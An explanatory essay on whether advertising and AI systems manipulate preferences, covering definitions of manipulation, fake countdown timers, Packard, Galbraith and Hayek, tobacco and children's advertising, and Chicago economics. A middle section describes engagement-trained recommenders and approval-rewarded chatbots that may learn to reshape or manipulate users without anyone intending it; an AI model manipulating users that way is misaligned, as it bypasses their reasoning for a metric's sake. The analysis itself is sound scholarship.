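# How far advertising and AI can manipulate human preferences

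## What it means to change or manipulate a preference

A preference is a lasting disposition to want one thing more than another, whereas a choice is a single act. Someone who prefers tea may still order coffee one morning because the tea has run out. Advertisers, shops, political campaigns and website owners spend heavily on influencing choices, and since the 1950s critics have accused them of influencing the preferences behind those choices too. Defenders reply that advertising mostly tells people what is for sale. The dispute concerns both persuasion and manipulation. Persuasion is any attempt to change a person's beliefs, wants or actions by communication. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning.

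The dispute extended to computers in the late 1990s, when the Stanford researcher B. J. Fogg began to write about persuasive technology, interactive products designed to change what users think or do. A program, Fogg observed, can respond to what the user does and adjust its next attempt, which a poster cannot do. He had in mind benign uses, such as helping people stop smoking, as well as commercial ones, and his definition of persuasion excluded coercion and deception. Later products that learn from millions of users make these adjustments automatically.

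### One purchase, five causes

Suppose a woman who has always drunk light-roast coffee gets an email from a roaster and buys a bag of its dark roast. The email could have caused the purchase in at least five ways. It may have given her new information, such as that the roaster delivers to her street, or only reminded her to buy coffee on the day she ran out. It may have left her with a false belief, such as that dark roast lowers blood pressure. A photograph of a steaming cup may have set off an urge that passed by the afternoon. Or the email may have changed her taste, so that six months later, when she has forgotten the email and both roasts cost the same, she still chooses the dark one.

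Only the change of taste is a preference shift, meaning a change in what a person wants that outlasts the message or system that caused it. The information and the reminder helped her get something she already wanted. The false belief misdirected her existing desire for good health, and her reason to buy disappears if someone corrects the belief. The urge was a new want, but it was gone by the end of the day.

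The roaster's accounts record one bag sold in every case. If the email goes to the whole mailing list and weekly sales rise from 1,000 bags to 1,100, nobody can tell from those two numbers which of the five causes, or what mix of them, raised sales. Repeat orders are somewhat better evidence but still inconclusive, because customers who still believe the claim about blood pressure will order again, as will those who have only learned about the delivery service. To establish that preferences shifted, a researcher would have to correct any false beliefs, stop the message, wait, and then compare these customers with similar people who never received it.

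Economists often avoid the problem by treating a person's choices as their preferences, an approach called revealed preference. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call this a partial model. They cite a formal result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that an observer cannot infer both how rational a person is and what that person prefers from behaviour without adding assumptions. The same purchase could come from a confused buyer whose tastes have not changed or a clear-headed buyer whose tastes have. Asking people directly is also unreliable, because they may answer untruthfully or be swayed by the wording of the question.

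One of the five causes can also lead to another. Franklin and colleagues point out that behaviour often comes before the preference. The woman who bought the coffee on an urge may find that she likes it, so a trick that changed one choice can cause a lasting change in taste. A change in preference is not harmful in itself. People take wine courses, for example, to acquire new preferences. They also have preferences about their own preferences (a smoker may wish not to want cigarettes) and about how their preferences change, which is why Franklin and colleagues distinguish permissible preference change from preference manipulation.

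### Persuasion, coercion and nudging

Whether a preference was changed by manipulation is a separate question from what changed. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales staff to work late. She can argue that shoppers stay out longer on summer evenings, so a late shift brings more commission, or she can offer overtime pay. Both are rational persuasion, which is generally innocent, because she gives the staff something to weigh and leaves the decision to them. If she threatens to sack anyone who goes home, she coerces them by leaving only one acceptable option, though they still know why they stayed. But if she has no power to carry out the threat, they stay because they falsely believe she can sack them, and Susser and colleagues count that as manipulation.

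The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "nudge" for a change in how options are presented that predictably alters people's behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing its cost. For example, a cafeteria manager nudges customers by putting fruit at eye level. Some nudges may also be manipulative, depending on how manipulation is defined.

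### Three definitions and a false countdown timer

A shopping page shows a discounted mattress next to a ten-minute countdown. When the clock reaches zero, it restarts and the price stays the same. Mathur et al. (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, used a program to scan about 11,000 shopping websites and found 393 countdown timers. The program revisited the sites every four hours for five days, and the researchers judged a timer deceptive if it reset or ran out while the offer remained valid. They found 157 deceptive timers on 140 sites. The British consumer authority, the CMA (2026), announced in May that the mattress firm Emma Sleep had admitted breaking consumer law with misleading timers and false claims of high demand.

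Many writers describe manipulation as influence that *bypasses reason*. Taken literally, this definition fits the popular picture of subliminal advertising, in which a message too brief to notice sends people out to buy a drink. It does not fit the fake timer, because a shopper who sees the clock, infers that the price is about to rise and decides to buy now is reasoning well from a false premise. A looser definition, that manipulation weakens reasoning, fits the timer better. Deceptive Patterns' *Fake urgency* explains that people under time pressure have less time to examine what they see and may also be anxious. But an honest timer on a sale that really ends at midnight has the same effect, and few people would call it manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) finds this problem with the approach in general. The strict definition excludes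 most of what people ordinarily call manipulation, including guilt trips and nagging, while a definition broad enough to cover every non-rational influence includes dressing smartly for an interview.

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as *hidden influence*, which affects a person's decision without that person's awareness, typically by exploiting some weakness in how people decide. The timer fits this definition even though it is the most conspicuous thing on the page, because the seller hides the fact that the deadline is false. Similarly, the staff who face the manager's empty threat know that she is pressing them but are mistaken about how. An honest timer hides nothing, so it doesn't count as manipulation under this definition, which seems right.

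This definition implies that open pressure can never be manipulative, and Susser and colleagues accept that. They imagine friends who show off fine martinis in front of someone who ought not to drink. If he can resist but gives in, his friends have persuaded him with bad reasons; if he truly cannot resist, they have coerced him. In a companion case, friends secretly plan to post articles about alcohol and weight gain where he will see them, and he stays sober. Susser and colleagues say these friends have manipulated him, even though he made what he himself considers the better decision. Critics find it hard to believe that open pressure is never manipulative, because nagging and emotional blackmail are among the plainest everyday examples of manipulation and the target nearly always notices them. The definition also implies that a shopper who knows the clock is false, and still hurries, has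 not been manipulated.

The philosopher Robert Noggle defines manipulation as an attempt to induce a *faulty mental state*: a false belief, an emotion that does not suit the situation, attention to something that hardly matters, or a desire for something the person has no reason to want. The false timer induces the first three. The shopper believes in a deadline that does not exist, feels unwarranted urgency, and watches the clock when she should be comparing mattresses. Open pressure is again harder to explain, because someone who gives in to nagging may not believe anything false. Noggle later widened his theory to cover such cases by defining manipulation as inducing a mistake, which can include acting against one's own better judgement.

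Of the three accounts, Noggle's is the clearest about the timer, but it is much harder to apply to a change of taste. Anyone can check whether a sale ended at midnight, but there is no comparable way to check whether a liking for dark roast or an expensive watch is faulty. Philosophers also disagree about whether to judge this by the influencer's own view of what is faulty or by an objective standard. The hidden-influence account is easier to apply to tastes, because one can ask whether the person knew what was influencing her. Recent research on AI tends to borrow from more than one account. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for instance, defines manipulation as exploiting vulnerabilities in how people make judgements, and adds that it often operates covertly.

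Under any of these definitions, we can judge whether an influence is manipulative without knowing whether it changed a choice or a preference. A false countdown timer may manipulate someone into buying a mattress but leave their taste in mattresses unchanged. The wine course does change a preference, although it involves no manipulation.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), distinguishes two kinds of harm from manipulation. It counts an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning as process harm, whether or not the attempt works. Outcome harm occurs only if the person's beliefs or behaviour change to their disadvantage. A shopper who sees a false countdown clock on a mattress sale, but had already decided to buy and would have paid the same price tomorrow, suffers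 process harm but loses no money. A shopper who buys a mattress she did not need because of the clock suffers both harms. An accurate car advertisement can also tempt a family into debt, which is a bad outcome without process harm.

Roessler and Susser (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, regard the damage to a person's autonomy as a deeper harm than the economic loss. Not everyone ranks the harms this way. Sunstein, in *Manipulation*, prefers to define manipulation before judging it, since it might be right to manipulate a spouse into avoiding a serious health risk.

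Researchers should measure process harm by counting attempts at manipulation, such as the guilt trips and false deadlines in a transcript, and outcome harm by assessing people before and after exposure. Akbulut and colleagues do both. Susser and colleagues hold that a failed attempt is not manipulation, because the word, like "deceive", implies success.

### How the systems work

**Advertising auctions.** When someone opens a web page, software auctions the advertising space in a fraction of a second. Advertisers have already entered what they will pay and whom they want to reach. On many platforms, the software multiplies each bid by the estimated chance that this person will click. A bid of £2 a click with a 1 per cent chance of a click is worth 2p to the platform on average. A rival bid of 50p with a 6 per cent chance is worth 3p, so it wins. The auction therefore steers advertisements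 towards people who were already likely to respond, and someone who buys after seeing an advertisement may have bought anyway.

A **recommender system** is software that selects and orders items for each user, as in a social media feed. It predicts what a user will do from the past behaviour of that user and of people with similar histories, then puts the items with the best predicted scores at the top. According to Franklin and colleagues, platforms have largely stopped relying on users' ratings because past behaviour predicts future behaviour better. A learning system's objective is the quantity it is designed to maximise. For a commercial feed, this is often some form of engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, watch time and return visits.

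**Reinforcement learning** is training by trial and error. The system takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to repeat the actions that earned more. If the reward is a click in the next few seconds, the system learns what this user will click on now. If the reward is the number of visits over the next three months, the system can also score well by making the user into someone who visits more. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) distinguishes this incentive to influence users from intent, covertness and harm. The objective creates the incentive if changing the user would raise the score, whether or not any engineer wants that result. Philosophers disagree about whether influence that no human intended counts as manipulation. Susser and colleagues require intent, while others would call a system manipulative if its designers took too little care over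 how it gets its results.

A chatbot runs on a language model, an AI system that produces text. Developers first train the model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents, then train it further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning. Part of the reward may come from human ratings, or from a second model that imitates the raters. The model builds its reply a fragment at a time from the conversation so far and from the operator's instructions, which the user usually cannot see. The operator can use those instructions to tell the model to promote a product.

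### How to read the experiments

In a randomised experiment, chance decides who receives the message and who does not. With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, including their prior tastes, so a later difference larger than luck would produce was caused by the message. The choice of comparison group matters a great deal. In *The Time is Ticking* (2023), 245 people did a simulated shopping task in which some saw no offer, some saw a discount, and some saw a discount with a deceptive timer. Both kinds of discount increased the preference for the discounted product. Without the group that saw only a discount, a researcher might have attributed the effect of the lower price to the timer. Because the task took place in a single session, "preference" there means a choice, in the terms used above.

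The same finding can look large or small depending on the unit used to report it. If 10 per cent of people who never saw the coffee email buy dark roast, against 12 per cent of those who did, the difference is 2 percentage points and the relative increase is 20 per cent. Sellers of advertising naturally prefer the second figure. An odds ratio compares the odds in each group, meaning the share who bought divided by the share who did not. Here the odds are 0.136 for people who saw the email and 0.111 for those who did not, so the ratio is about 1.23, where 1 would mean no difference. For rare events the odds ratio stays close to the relative increase, but for common ones it is much larger. A rise from 50 to 60 per cent is also a relative increase of 20 per cent, but its odds ratio is 1.5.

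For ratings and attitude scales, researchers often report a standardised effect, which is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If the email raises the average liking for dark roast from 50 to 54 on a 100-point scale, and the standard deviation is 20, the standardised effect is 0.2, which is small by convention. If the scores follow the usual bell curve, a random person from the email group would outscore a random person from the other group about 56% of the time.

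Every such figure has a margin of error. With 1,000 people in each group, the 2-point difference in purchases has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.7 to +4.7 points, so the email might have had no effect. With 10,000 in each group, the interval narrows to 1.1 to 2.9 points. Most advertisements influence few people, so small trials usually provide very little evidence about whether they work.

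### Three views and where they part

One view, which the economist John Kenneth Galbraith made famous in 1958, is that advertising creates wants people would not otherwise have. A second is that advertising mainly informs people about what is on sale and persuades few of them. The third and newest is that AI systems trained for engagement or approval will change their users in ways that increase it, whether or not anyone intends this.

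People who hold these views disagree about whether advertising changes lasting preferences or only individual choices, and about how large either effect is. They also disagree about whether a message can influence people who never notice it, and how much it helps a persuader to know a person's history and personality. AI systems raise further questions about whether months of using a ranked feed change what a user wants, whether a chatbot rewarded for approval learns to manipulate people without being instructed to, and how much it can influence people when someone does instruct it to. If any of these effects is large, it also matters whether labels or laws can protect people.

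## The view that advertising creates wants

The oldest of these three views took its modern form in the United States between the 1920s and the 1950s. In those decades advertisers came to reach nearly every home, through radio and then television, and began to hire psychologists who promised to uncover customers' unconscious desires. Critics concluded that businesses were now creating desires as well as the goods to satisfy them. Galbraith further concluded that satisfying such desires is weak evidence that people are better off.

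### Sponsored broadcasting

When American stations began regular radio broadcasts around 1920, nobody knew who would pay for the programmes. In August 1922 the telephone company AT&T sold a property firm ten minutes on its New York station, WEAF, to advertise flats in Queens. By the mid-1930s sponsors paid for most of the popular evening shows on the national networks. The sponsor's advertising agency usually hired the writers and performers and put the brand in the title, while the network supplied little more than airtime. Procter & Gamble and other soap makers paid for daily serials aimed at housewives, which is why these became known as "soap operas".

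Television took over this arrangement. The tobacco company R. J. Reynolds sponsored NBC's evening news as the *Camel News Caravan* and kept "no smoking" signs off the screen. According to Packard's *The Hidden Persuaders* (1957), Edward Weiss, who ran a Chicago advertising agency, thought an exciting mystery show unsuitable because viewers had to be calm to take in the commercial. But programmes grew expensive, and in 1959 Congress heard that producers had rigged sponsored quiz shows. The networks then took control of most programmes and sold advertisers short slots in them, but still needed audiences that advertisers would pay to reach.

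Readers can skip printed advertisements, but a company that pays for dramas and news can influence what seems normal without mentioning its product. Sponsors certainly had this opportunity, but it is harder to establish whether they used it to change what anyone wanted. The most famous success stories come from people who sold this kind of influence as a service.

### Bernays, Dichter and motivation research

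Edward Bernays, a nephew of Sigmund Freud, had worked for the American propaganda agency in the First World War and thought its methods would also work in peacetime. *Edward Bernays* (Mostegel, 2019) describes his speciality as staging events that newspapers would report as news while the client stayed out of sight. In 1929 the president of the American Tobacco Company told him that the company would nearly double its female market if women smoked outdoors as well as indoors. Bernays consulted a psychoanalyst, who suggested that women saw cigarettes as "torches of freedom". On Easter Sunday ten young women lit cigarettes on Fifth Avenue. Bernays's secretary, posing as a women's rights campaigner, told a reporter that she had the idea when a man in the street asked her to put out her cigarette, and the press never named American Tobacco.

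Textbooks still credit the "Torches of Freedom" march with starting a national debate and persuading women to smoke in public. Historians had generally relied on Bernays as their only source for this. Murphree (2015), in *Edward Bernays's 1929 "Torches of Freedom" march*, checked newspapers from the time and found plenty of coverage, but much less enthusiasm than Bernays claimed and little sign of a large effect. The deception is well documented, so the march was an attempt at manipulation on the hidden-influence account, whether or not it persuaded women to smoke.

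Ernest Dichter, a Viennese psychologist who reached New York in 1938, made larger claims for a more systematic method. He and his rivals called it motivation research, and it applied the techniques of clinical psychology to shopping. It addressed the real problem that customers give misleading answers. Packard tells of a brewery that asked its customers whether they drank its light or its regular beer. They chose light by more than three to one, although the company had for years brewed nine times as much regular. In a *depth interview*, the researcher therefore avoided direct questions and encouraged the customer to ramble about the pleasures, worries and memories they associated with a product. Some researchers also used ink blots, unfinished sentences or cartoons with empty speech balloons. The findings depended heavily on who interpreted the responses.

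Dichter's work for the tea industry shows the whole process. By 1946 Americans drank a third as much tea per head as they had in 1900. His staff interviewed consumers and concluded that the industry's own advertisements were making the decline worse. The advertisements recommended tea to people who felt tired, irritable or on the verge of a cold, so people who felt well drank coffee. People also thought of tea as a drink for club ladies and "sissies", and the pale blues and yellows of the advertisements did nothing to correct this. Dichter also blamed the pride in the Boston Tea Party that Americans learned at school. He advised the industry to make tea seem robust. The new advertisements were bright red, promised a hot and hearty drink, and showed burly men gulping iced tea from the pitcher. Packard reports that sales rose by as much as 25 per cent in test areas and, on the most conservative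 estimate he had seen, by 13 per cent in two years.

These figures could reflect a change in preferences, but they also have several other possible explanations. Packard gives no sales figures for similar towns that kept the old advertisements. If the two years included 1954, a frost in Brazil had also made coffee much more expensive. Some of the new customers may have always liked tea and just stopped being embarrassed to order it.

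Dichter's first American project, for Ivory soap, is evidence against exaggerated accounts of his influence. He interviewed people about their baths, decided that bathing was a ritual for washing away one's old self, and wrote a slogan about getting "a fresh start". *Ernest Dichter and Motivation Research* (Schwarzkopf and Gries, 2010) records that the slogan soon disappeared and that the research director of the soap's advertising agency reportedly found the work rather useless. *To Thine Own Self Be True* (Furst, 2015) defends Dichter's originality but also quotes the marketing scholar Ronald Fullerton, who called Dichter's findings questionable and noted that Dichter seldom reported failures.

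The field's best evidence came from a comparison by the psychologist Mason Haire, which Packard also describes. Haire wrote two shopping lists that were identical except that one had ordinary coffee and the other instant. He showed each list to a different group of fifty women and asked them to describe the shopper. Nearly half of those who saw the instant coffee called her lazy and a poor planner. In the other group, one woman called her lazy and six called her a poor planner. So a product can carry a social meaning that customers would not mention if asked why they avoid it. Advertisers can try to exploit or change that meaning, although Haire did not test whether advertising had created it or could change it.

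### Packard's argument

Packard was a magazine journalist, and his book sold in the millions. Alongside the anecdotes, he argued that by the mid-1950s American factories could produce more than people felt any need to buy. He quotes a publishing executive who estimated that consumers were under no immediate pressure to buy perhaps 40 per cent of output, and who warned of a depression if they didn't buy it. Most households already owned a working stove and a car, so manufacturers had to make them dissatisfied with what they had, a strategy the trade called "psychological obsolescence". Competing brands were often so alike that customers had no rational reason to choose one over another, and depth research promised a way to influence their choice without appealing to their judgement.

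Packard thought advertisers' worst offence was invading "the privacy of our minds". He didn't mind people buying a sailboat for foolish reasons, as long as the reasons were their own.

Packard's evidence is weaker than his tone suggests. Much of it consists of what consultants told him or the trade press, and he devotes a chapter to doubts about whether their methods worked. The research director of one agency, which had made nearly a hundred such studies, admitted that 20 to 30 per cent of its investigations found nothing useful. Packard also believed that people cannot be seriously manipulated if they know it is happening. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that advertising gives people new and lasting wants, since people who learn how they came to like dark roast coffee do not usually stop liking it.

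### Galbraith's dependence effect

Galbraith's argument in *The Affluent Society* (1958, revised 1998) starts from a standard principle of economics, diminishing marginal utility, and does not assume that advertisers have secret techniques. Under this principle, the more of something a person has, the less an extra unit is worth to them. A loaf of bread matters far more to a hungry family than to one with a full larder. People presumably buy the most important things first, so as a country gets richer, each addition to its output should matter less.

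Economists defended ever-higher production by arguing that rich people buy new kinds of goods, and that no one can prove a man enjoys his new car less than he once enjoyed a dry roof, because his wants have changed. Galbraith found this implausible but admitted that he could not refute it. He instead attacked the assumption that wants exist first and production then meets them. If production also creates the wants, then meeting them is no longer a reason to value production. He imagined a man whom demons torment each morning with a passion for silk shirts or kitchenware. Everyone should applaud the man's efforts to find these goods, unless he had bred the demons himself, in which case he might do better to have fewer of them.

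Galbraith thought that production creates wants both passively, when people see what their neighbours have and want it too, and actively, through advertising and salesmanship. He called this the *dependence effect*, and concluded that one can no longer assume people are better off when output is higher. They may be equally well off, with more goods and correspondingly more wants.

Galbraith's conclusion is much more convincing if goods matter because they relieve the discomfort of wanting than if they matter because people enjoy them. Suppose a household has eight of the ten things it wants. Production rises enough to supply two more, but the advertising needed to sell them creates two new wants. The household now has ten of the twelve things it wants, so it is still two short. It has two more things to enjoy, but no less discomfort from wanting.

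Galbraith did not object to frivolous wants, a point his followers often missed. He thought a good case could be made for satisfying even bizarre or immoral wants, as long as the process of satisfying them had not created them. His evidence that advertising created wants was thin. He pointed to the amount businesses spent on it, about $110 billion in the United States in 1987, and argued that a hungry man does not need an advertisement to tell him to eat. The spending shows that firms expected to sell more, but detergent makers, for example, could have been competing for customers who already wanted detergent.

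### Hayek's reply

The economist Friedrich Hayek replied in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961). He accepted Galbraith's premise that people would not want most things if nobody produced them, but denied that anything followed from it. He argued that innate wants are probably limited to food, shelter and sex, and that people learn all the others. Nobody wanted novels before there were novels, and schools deliberately teach children to like literature, yet this does not make literature worthless. Hayek wrote that Galbraith's argument, if valid, would condemn the whole of human culture.

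Hayek also argued that no single firm controls what consumers want, although Galbraith's language suggested that producers do. Each producer competes with all the others and with the example of friends and neighbours, and producers together form one part of the environment in which tastes develop. Hayek conceded that if a producer really could determine what consumers wanted, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity".

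Hayek is right that a want can be learned and still be important. But a defender of Galbraith can answer this first objection by noting that his claim is also about evidence. When a company spends money to make people want its product, its sales are not independent evidence of the good it does. A literature teacher also creates wants, but she doesn't usually earn a royalty on the novels, and her pupils can later examine the taste she gave them and decide whether they are glad of it.

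The second objection is stronger against the claim that one brand can control its customers than against the claim that advertising as a whole raises the desire for goods. Rival car makers cancel out some of each other's efforts, but they all promote car ownership, and very few companies pay to promote spending less or taking more time off. Hayek's neighbours are not an independent check either, because, as he pointed out, consumers swayed by producers go on to influence others.

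Hayek is right, as a matter of logic, that the origin of a want does not settle its value. But satisfying a want is still poor evidence that the buyer benefits when the seller created the want and the buyer would disown it on reflection. How many wants meet both conditions is an empirical question, and cigarettes are the obvious case to examine.

### Cigarettes

Lawsuits by American states in the 1990s forced tobacco companies to release millions of pages of internal documents. In a 1973 memorandum on brands for the youth market, Claude Teague of R. J. Reynolds wrote that beginners find the physical effects of smoking unfamiliar or unpleasant. He said they start, and continue while they learn to smoke, because they expect psychological benefits, such as help fitting in. In a 1984 strategy report, his colleague Diane Burrows called younger adults the only source of "replacement smokers" and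 noted that only 5 per cent of smokers started after the age of 24.

Teague was describing how a single choice can lead to a lasting preference. An image persuades someone to try a product she does not yet enjoy, and nicotine then makes her want it. About two-thirds of American smokers say they would like to stop, so, unlike a taste for novels, this want also fails the test of reflection. If advertising recruits even a modest share of new smokers, cigarettes fit Galbraith's description closely.

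The documents are good evidence of what the companies were trying to do, but weaker evidence of how far they succeeded. Smoking was common among men in the Soviet Union, which had almost no commercial cigarette advertising, so friends and addiction can sustain the habit by themselves.

The American ban on broadcast cigarette advertising did not settle whether advertising creates demand for cigarettes. From 1967, regulators required stations that carried cigarette commercials to give airtime to anti-smoking messages. Congress banned the commercials from January 1971, and most of the anti-smoking messages disappeared with them. Cigarette consumption per adult fell by about 7 per cent between 1967 and 1970, then rose by about 4 per cent over the next three years. The rise does not prove that the commercials had no effect on smoking, because the loss of anti-smoking messages may have offset the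 effect of the ban, and the companies moved their money into print, posters and sponsorship.

### Advertising to children

Hayek's consumer compares rival offers before choosing, but young children may not know that they are looking at an offer. Packard describes a Chicago agency that wanted to sell home permanents for little girls, whose mothers thought they were too young to have their hair waved. The agency gave girls psychological tests disguised as games, and reported that they associated straight hair with being lonely and unloved. It then built a television commercial around that fear. Packard remarks that hair-product companies had already spent decades telling American women that wavy hair made them lovely. Earlier advertising may therefore have created the want that the agency discovered.

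In the 1970s the campaign group Action for Children's Television pressed for regulation of advertising to children. Its founder, Peggy Charren, complained on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Children + TV Ads* that advertising agencies owned most of the research on the subject and used it to sell to children more effectively. In 1978 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, proposed banning all television advertising to children too young to understand that commercials are meant to sell them something. The FTC also proposed banning advertisements to children aged roughly eight to eleven for the sugary products that did most damage to teeth, according to *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* by Tracy Westen, who ran the proceeding.

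The FTC could not call a truthful commercial for sweets false, so it relied mainly on "unfairness", a legal standard that had few precedents, according to *The "Kid-Vid" Crusade* (Foote and Mnookin 1980). The agency had used an earlier version of the standard in a 1964 rule on cigarettes. The law firm Collier Shannon Scott considers that version too loose to have kept the agency within its legal limits.

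Advertisers, toy makers and Kellogg sued, and the trial judge, Gesell (1978), barred the FTC's chairman from the agency's proceeding for prejudging it. An appeals court later reversed the ruling, but by then the *Washington Post* had mocked the agency as a "national nanny" and Congress was losing patience. In 1980 Congress took away the FTC's power to make rules against children's advertising on the ground that it was unfair, and the agency dropped the proceeding the following year. Its staff still thought that the youngest children could not understand or discount commercials, but had concluded that no workable ban could protect them without also removing advertising from programmes that many older children and adults watched.

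The proposal therefore failed for political and practical reasons, and nobody refuted the concern behind it. But a child's failure to recognise a sales pitch shows only that the means of persuasion are suspect, not that the child will still prefer the advertised cereal ten years later.

### Calo and Zuboff on personal data

Hayek denied that particular producers could determine the wants of particular consumers. The modern version of the view is largely that this has become easier. In 1999 the legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar used the term "market manipulation" for the way companies exploit mental weaknesses that nearly everyone shares, for example by charging $9.99 because it looks closer to $9 than to $10. Calo (2014), in *Digital Market Manipulation*, argues that companies with detailed records of each customer can also discover an individual's particular weaknesses, choose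 the kind of appeal that works on that person, and even bring about the moment of weakness.

Packard's book describes a 1950s project in which Weiss's agency studied how women's moods varied over the menstrual cycle, in order to sell them cake mix. Everyone saw the same magazine page, so Weiss recommended that a single advertisement offer something new to try for women who felt creative and "no fuss" for women who felt tired. An online seller that could infer a woman's mood could show her only the appeal that suited it that day.

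David Vladeck, a former head of consumer protection at the FTC, agreed with Calo about the power of digital marketing. But he thought that other factors might reduce some of the risks, that regulators could already deal with some of the worst abuses, and that some of Calo's proposed restrictions might violate the constitutional protection of speech. Calo shows that companies have a motive and increasingly the means to manipulate customers, but neither he nor Vladeck reported an experiment, so it remains unclear how much customers' behaviour changes.

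In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff makes the broader claim that companies moved from observing people's behaviour to steering it. On her account, Google found in the early 2000s that it held more data about its users than it needed to improve its search results, and that it could use the surplus to predict which advertisements they would click. Predictions of behaviour then became a product, and she argues that companies began to influence behaviour because that was the surest way to predict it. One of her examples is *Pokémon Go*, a mobile phone game that sent players to real locations to find virtual creatures. Businesses paid to be among those locations, and the game brought them customers.

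This differs from Galbraith's claim that advertising creates wants. A player who follows a cartoon creature into a restaurant and buys a burger has changed his route and perhaps his lunch, but he may still want the same things as before. Much of Zuboff's evidence also comes from companies' own statements about what their technology can do. The writer Cory Doctorow objected in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that she takes their sales talk too literally. Historians made the same mistake when they took Bernays's sales talk literally.

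### What would refute the view

Defenders of the claim that advertising creates wants can always explain a failed campaign by saying that a rival's was stronger, so no single failure could refute the claim. A fair test would extend the coffee-email comparison to a whole type of product, with one group seeing heavy advertising for several years and the other seeing very little. If both groups wanted the product equally some time after the advertising stopped, the advertising would have created no lasting want, even if it had sold a lot of the product.

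Galbraith's version also requires evidence that advertising increases how much people want in total. If advertising only moves customers from one detergent to another, or from holidays to cars, it may well shape tastes without creating the ever-growing wants he described. Even proof that advertising only redirects spending would not rule out his passive route, in which people want more because they envy their neighbours.

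His conclusion about welfare would need a different kind of evidence. Researchers could tell people how they had come to want something and ask whether they were still glad to want it. If they endorsed wants from advertisements as readily as wants from parents and friends, Hayek would be right that the source makes no difference.

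## The view that advertising mainly informs and persuades little

Hayek accepted that advertising might help shape people's wants but denied that this made those wants unimportant. From the 1960s, a group of economists, many at the University of Chicago, questioned whether it shaped wants at all. *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell 2003), a survey of the field, reports that most earlier economists who wrote about advertising thought it altered tastes and created artificial brand loyalty. The Chicago economists replied that shoppers know little about what is for sale, that finding out is expensive, and that advertising is the market's remedy. Some psychologists have since argued that people are much harder to persuade than critics of advertising assume.

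### Prices, quality and the cost of finding out

In 1961 George Stigler argued that shops can charge different prices for the same thing because customers do not know what every shop charges. Suppose half the shops in a town sell a bag of coffee for £6 and half for £10. A customer who tries one shop at random pays £8 on average. If she tries two and buys from the cheaper, she pays £7 on average, and with three she pays £6.50. If each visit costs her 75p in time and bus fares, it is worth visiting a second shop but not a third. An advertisement with the price and address of a £6 shop saves her the search without changing her taste in coffee, and the £10 shops must cut their prices or lose customers.

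If advertising mainly informs people, it should lower prices, whereas advertising that attached people to brands would let firms raise them. Benham (2013, first published in 1972) points out that theory alone cannot predict which effect is larger. He compared American states that allowed opticians to advertise with states that restricted it, and found that customers in the restrictive states paid about a quarter more for eyeglasses on average.

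Most television commercials mention neither a price nor an address. In *Advertising as Information*, Nelson (1974) tried to explain how even these could inform buyers. He distinguished qualities that a buyer can inspect before paying, such as the style of a dress, from qualities she discovers only by use, such as the taste of tinned tuna. A seller gains little by lying about the dress. Claims about the tuna's taste tell buyers little, since every producer would call its own the tastiest. But Nelson thought buyers could still learn something from knowing that the producer had paid to advertise.

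Suppose a £1 million campaign gets 500,000 people to buy a bag of coffee, on which the roaster makes £1. If they dislike it and never buy it again, the roaster loses £500,000 after paying for the campaign. If they like it and buy five bags each in total, the roaster gains £1.5 million. Roasters who expect repeat custom therefore have more reason to advertise, and a customer who picks heavily advertised brands will do fairly well even if she picks them because she likes the actor in the advert. Nelson wrote that people who believe paid endorsements "are deceived into doing what they should do anyway".

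The conclusion depends on what the products cost to make. Bagwell cites the economist Richard Schmalensee's objection that poor products may be cheaper to make. If the roaster of a nasty coffee earns £3 on the first bag, the same campaign makes £500,000 even if nobody buys a second. Nelson also noted that all 58 advertisements the FTC found deceptive about quality in the first half of 1965 concerned qualities a buyer could not check before paying. That fits his theory, but it also means that the market protects buyers least when they cannot check quality in advance, which is when they most need protection.

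Advertisements sometimes put people off, which is better evidence that they inform people. In *Advertising, the matchmaker*, Anand and Shachar (2011) modelled how viewers respond to promotions for television programmes and concluded that an informative promotion can make someone less likely to watch. For example, a viewer may learn from a trailer that a comedy doesn't suit her taste and decide not to watch it.

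### Stigler and Becker on stable tastes

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* ("there is no disputing about tastes"), opposed Galbraith more directly. They proposed that economists treat tastes as constant over time and much the same for everyone, and explain differences in behaviour by differences in prices and incomes.

On their account, people buy goods to produce something else they want, such as warmth, prestige or the enjoyment of music. Someone who listens to a lot of music gets better at appreciating it, so each hour gives her more enjoyment and she may listen more, even though her desire for musical enjoyment hasn't changed.

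They explained advertising in the same way, with the equation Z = g(A)x. Here x is the quantity of the product, Z is the amount of what a customer ultimately wants, and g is how much Z she thinks each unit of the product provides. Advertising, A, raises g. If the product's price is p, the effective price of one unit of Z is p/g. Suppose a £6 bag of coffee gives a customer one unit of prestige, and advertising convinces her that it gives 1.2. The effective price of prestige falls from £6 to £5, and she responds as she would to any price cut.

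The belief behind g can be false, since Stigler and Becker refer to knowledge "whether real or fancied". A bogus claim about blood pressure would fit their equation as well as a true one, so someone could accept their account of tastes and still think that advertisers manipulate people. Stigler and Becker conceded that nobody can directly prove that tastes are stable, and asked economists to judge the assumption by whether it explains behavior better than the alternative.

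### Becker and Murphy's model

Becker and Murphy's *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad* (1993) treats an advertisement as something people consume alongside the product, which doesn't have to change what anyone believes. In Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes*, Murphy compares the advertisement and the product to films and popcorn. These are complements, meaning that having one makes the other worth more. Trainers, for example, may be more fun to wear for someone who has watched a champion win in them. The advertisement is a "good" if people would pay to see it and a "bad" if they would have to be paid to see it.

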